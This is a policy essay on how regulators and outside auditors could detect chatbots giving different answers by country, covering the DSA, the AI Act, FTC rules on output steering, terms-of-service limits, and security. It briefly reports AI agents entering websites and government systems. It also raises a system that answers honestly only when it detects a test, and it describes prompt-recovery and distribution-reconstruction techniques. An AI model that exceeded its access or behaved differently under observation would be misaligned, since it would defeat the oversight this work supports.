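Article 34 of the DSA comes closest to covering regional variants. It requires OpenAI to assess, at least once a year, the risks that ChatGPT creates in the EU, including risks to free expression, public debate and elections. The assessment must take account of regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. If ChatGPT avoided questions about an election only in Hungary, OpenAI would struggle to justify leaving that out. But the Act does not require a list of every difference between countries. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit each year and publish both the assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential information before publishing them.

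Article 40 could give regulators and researchers access to the underlying evidence. The Commission can require OpenAI to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data to study the same risks, and that data might include the prompts and filter rules for each country. OpenAI can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

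These powers are limited. The designation covers only ChatGPT, not other companies' chatbots, and probably not products that other companies build with OpenAI's API. The risks being studied must arise in the EU, so a researcher could not easily use the Act to find out what users in Dubai get. Article 14 requires services to explain their content restrictions in their terms, but it refers to information that users provide, which does not clearly include sentences the chatbot writes.

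The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless that is obvious, and requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. These developers must also keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, which can request it and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model itself. None of these rules requires a company to tell the public that its model's answers differ by country.

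The AI Act's voluntary code of practice goes somewhat further for the most capable models. As quoted by the Future of Life Institute, developers that sign it commit to giving the AI Office a report that describes how they intend a model to behave, lists the topics on which it should refuse and includes the system prompt. The public may never see this report. Because the code refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, a company with different prompts for different countries could argue that it only has to submit the main one.

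### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no comparable law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) would apply that power to hidden steering of chatbots. In the FTC's view, a company that distorts its system's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological goals could be deceiving its customers.

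National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* explains that steering would include configuring a system to avoid controversial topics or limit the company's legal exposure. An unannounced instruction to avoid one country's politics fits that description. The company could defend itself by disclosing the steering, but the notice has to be clear and conspicuous, so putting it in the terms of service would not be enough. OpenAI has promised to mark legally required omissions in each ChatGPT answer, which would probably be enough disclosure for those omissions.

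The FTC is less certain to protect users abroad. The FTC Act covers foreign commerce if the practice is likely to cause foreseeable harm in the United States or involves important conduct there. A company that writes the instructions for its Emirati version in San Francisco might meet the second condition, but the FTC may have little interest in bringing such a case.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that advertising a product as something it is not can be deceptive, whatever the company's motive. But he objects that the FTC treats slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as promises of undistorted answers without evidence that consumers read them that way. He also finds the proposal one-sided, because its examples are mostly left-wing objectives while it exempts some safety refusals. A policy statement would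 also not be binding. Sayyed suggests that the FTC first gather facts, possibly with its power to order companies to file special reports. The FTC could use such an order to ask each company which of its answers, prompts and filters vary by country.

Separately, the FTC is investigating AI companies. It demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the subject as possible violations of consumer protection law. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

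Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) traces the inquiry to incidents since July in which AI agents entered websites and government systems. As of early November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company. None of these reports mentions differences between countries. Documents about safeguards and marketing might contain relevant information, but people outside the FTC can't assume that it is asking about such differences.

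### Terms of service and protection for auditors

Most regional audits will therefore still depend on outsiders, who often have to break a company's rules to carry them out. In 2025 OpenAI's terms of use prohibited extracting output automatically, trying to discover the underlying components of its models, and bypassing its protective measures. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibited bots and scripts except through the API. Read literally, these rules cover a script that types questions into a website, and arguably an attempt to recover a system prompt. Companies also restrict which countries people may use their services from, so connecting through a VPN can itself be a breach.

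A company is unlikely to sue, but it can close an account at any time. Losing an account is a bigger problem for regional work than for most research, because accounts registered in a particular country, with a local phone number and payment card, are slow to replace. Losing the Dubai accounts halfway through would ruin the comparison.

In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbour, in which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The main argument for it is that a company should not be able to decide who checks its claims. Companies can object that someone trying to misuse a model could pose as a researcher. An independent body could vet researchers in advance, as national regulators do under the DSA, or review suspensions afterwards.

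Auditors who work with a company's permission may have less control over what they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over outside evaluators' publications because they worry about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which draws on the same Reuters report, adds that Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, although the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it usually removes only confidential information, but in one report about an incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it also changed the structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said their main findings remained.

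More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation. Giving a company the right to approve what auditors publish would be especially awkward in a regional audit, because the wording of a rule written for one government is both the finding and the kind of detail the company might call confidential.

### Security, cost and gaming

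Developers have a security reason to limit what their APIs return, because a model's full probability distribution can help an outsider copy parts of the model. Cai and colleagues recount how researchers reconstructed a full distribution using a feature that adjusts the scores of chosen tokens, after which several major providers removed or restricted the feature. Kim and Lee's standard requires much less, a single value for a token the user has already seen, though a provider would still have to check what someone could learn by combining many such values.

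The objection that these measures cost too much is stronger for some than for others. A model has to calculate a token's probability before choosing it, so returning that probability takes almost no extra computation. Publishing a prompt also takes little effort. Attestation requires new hardware settings, open-source software and support staff, and a company with dozens of data centres would reasonably want to know the cost for its own largest models before agreeing. It could start with one product in two regions.

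Both disclosure and audits can be gamed. Publishing filter rules makes them easier to evade, which is a good reason to keep instructions about weapons private but a much weaker reason to withhold a rule about an election. In an audit, a company might return honest log probabilities only when it detects a test. Regulators can avoid this problem by requesting records of conversations that ordinary users had before the company knew anyone would check. Those records contain private messages, so a regulator would need to remove personal details or have the company run the analysis under supervision.
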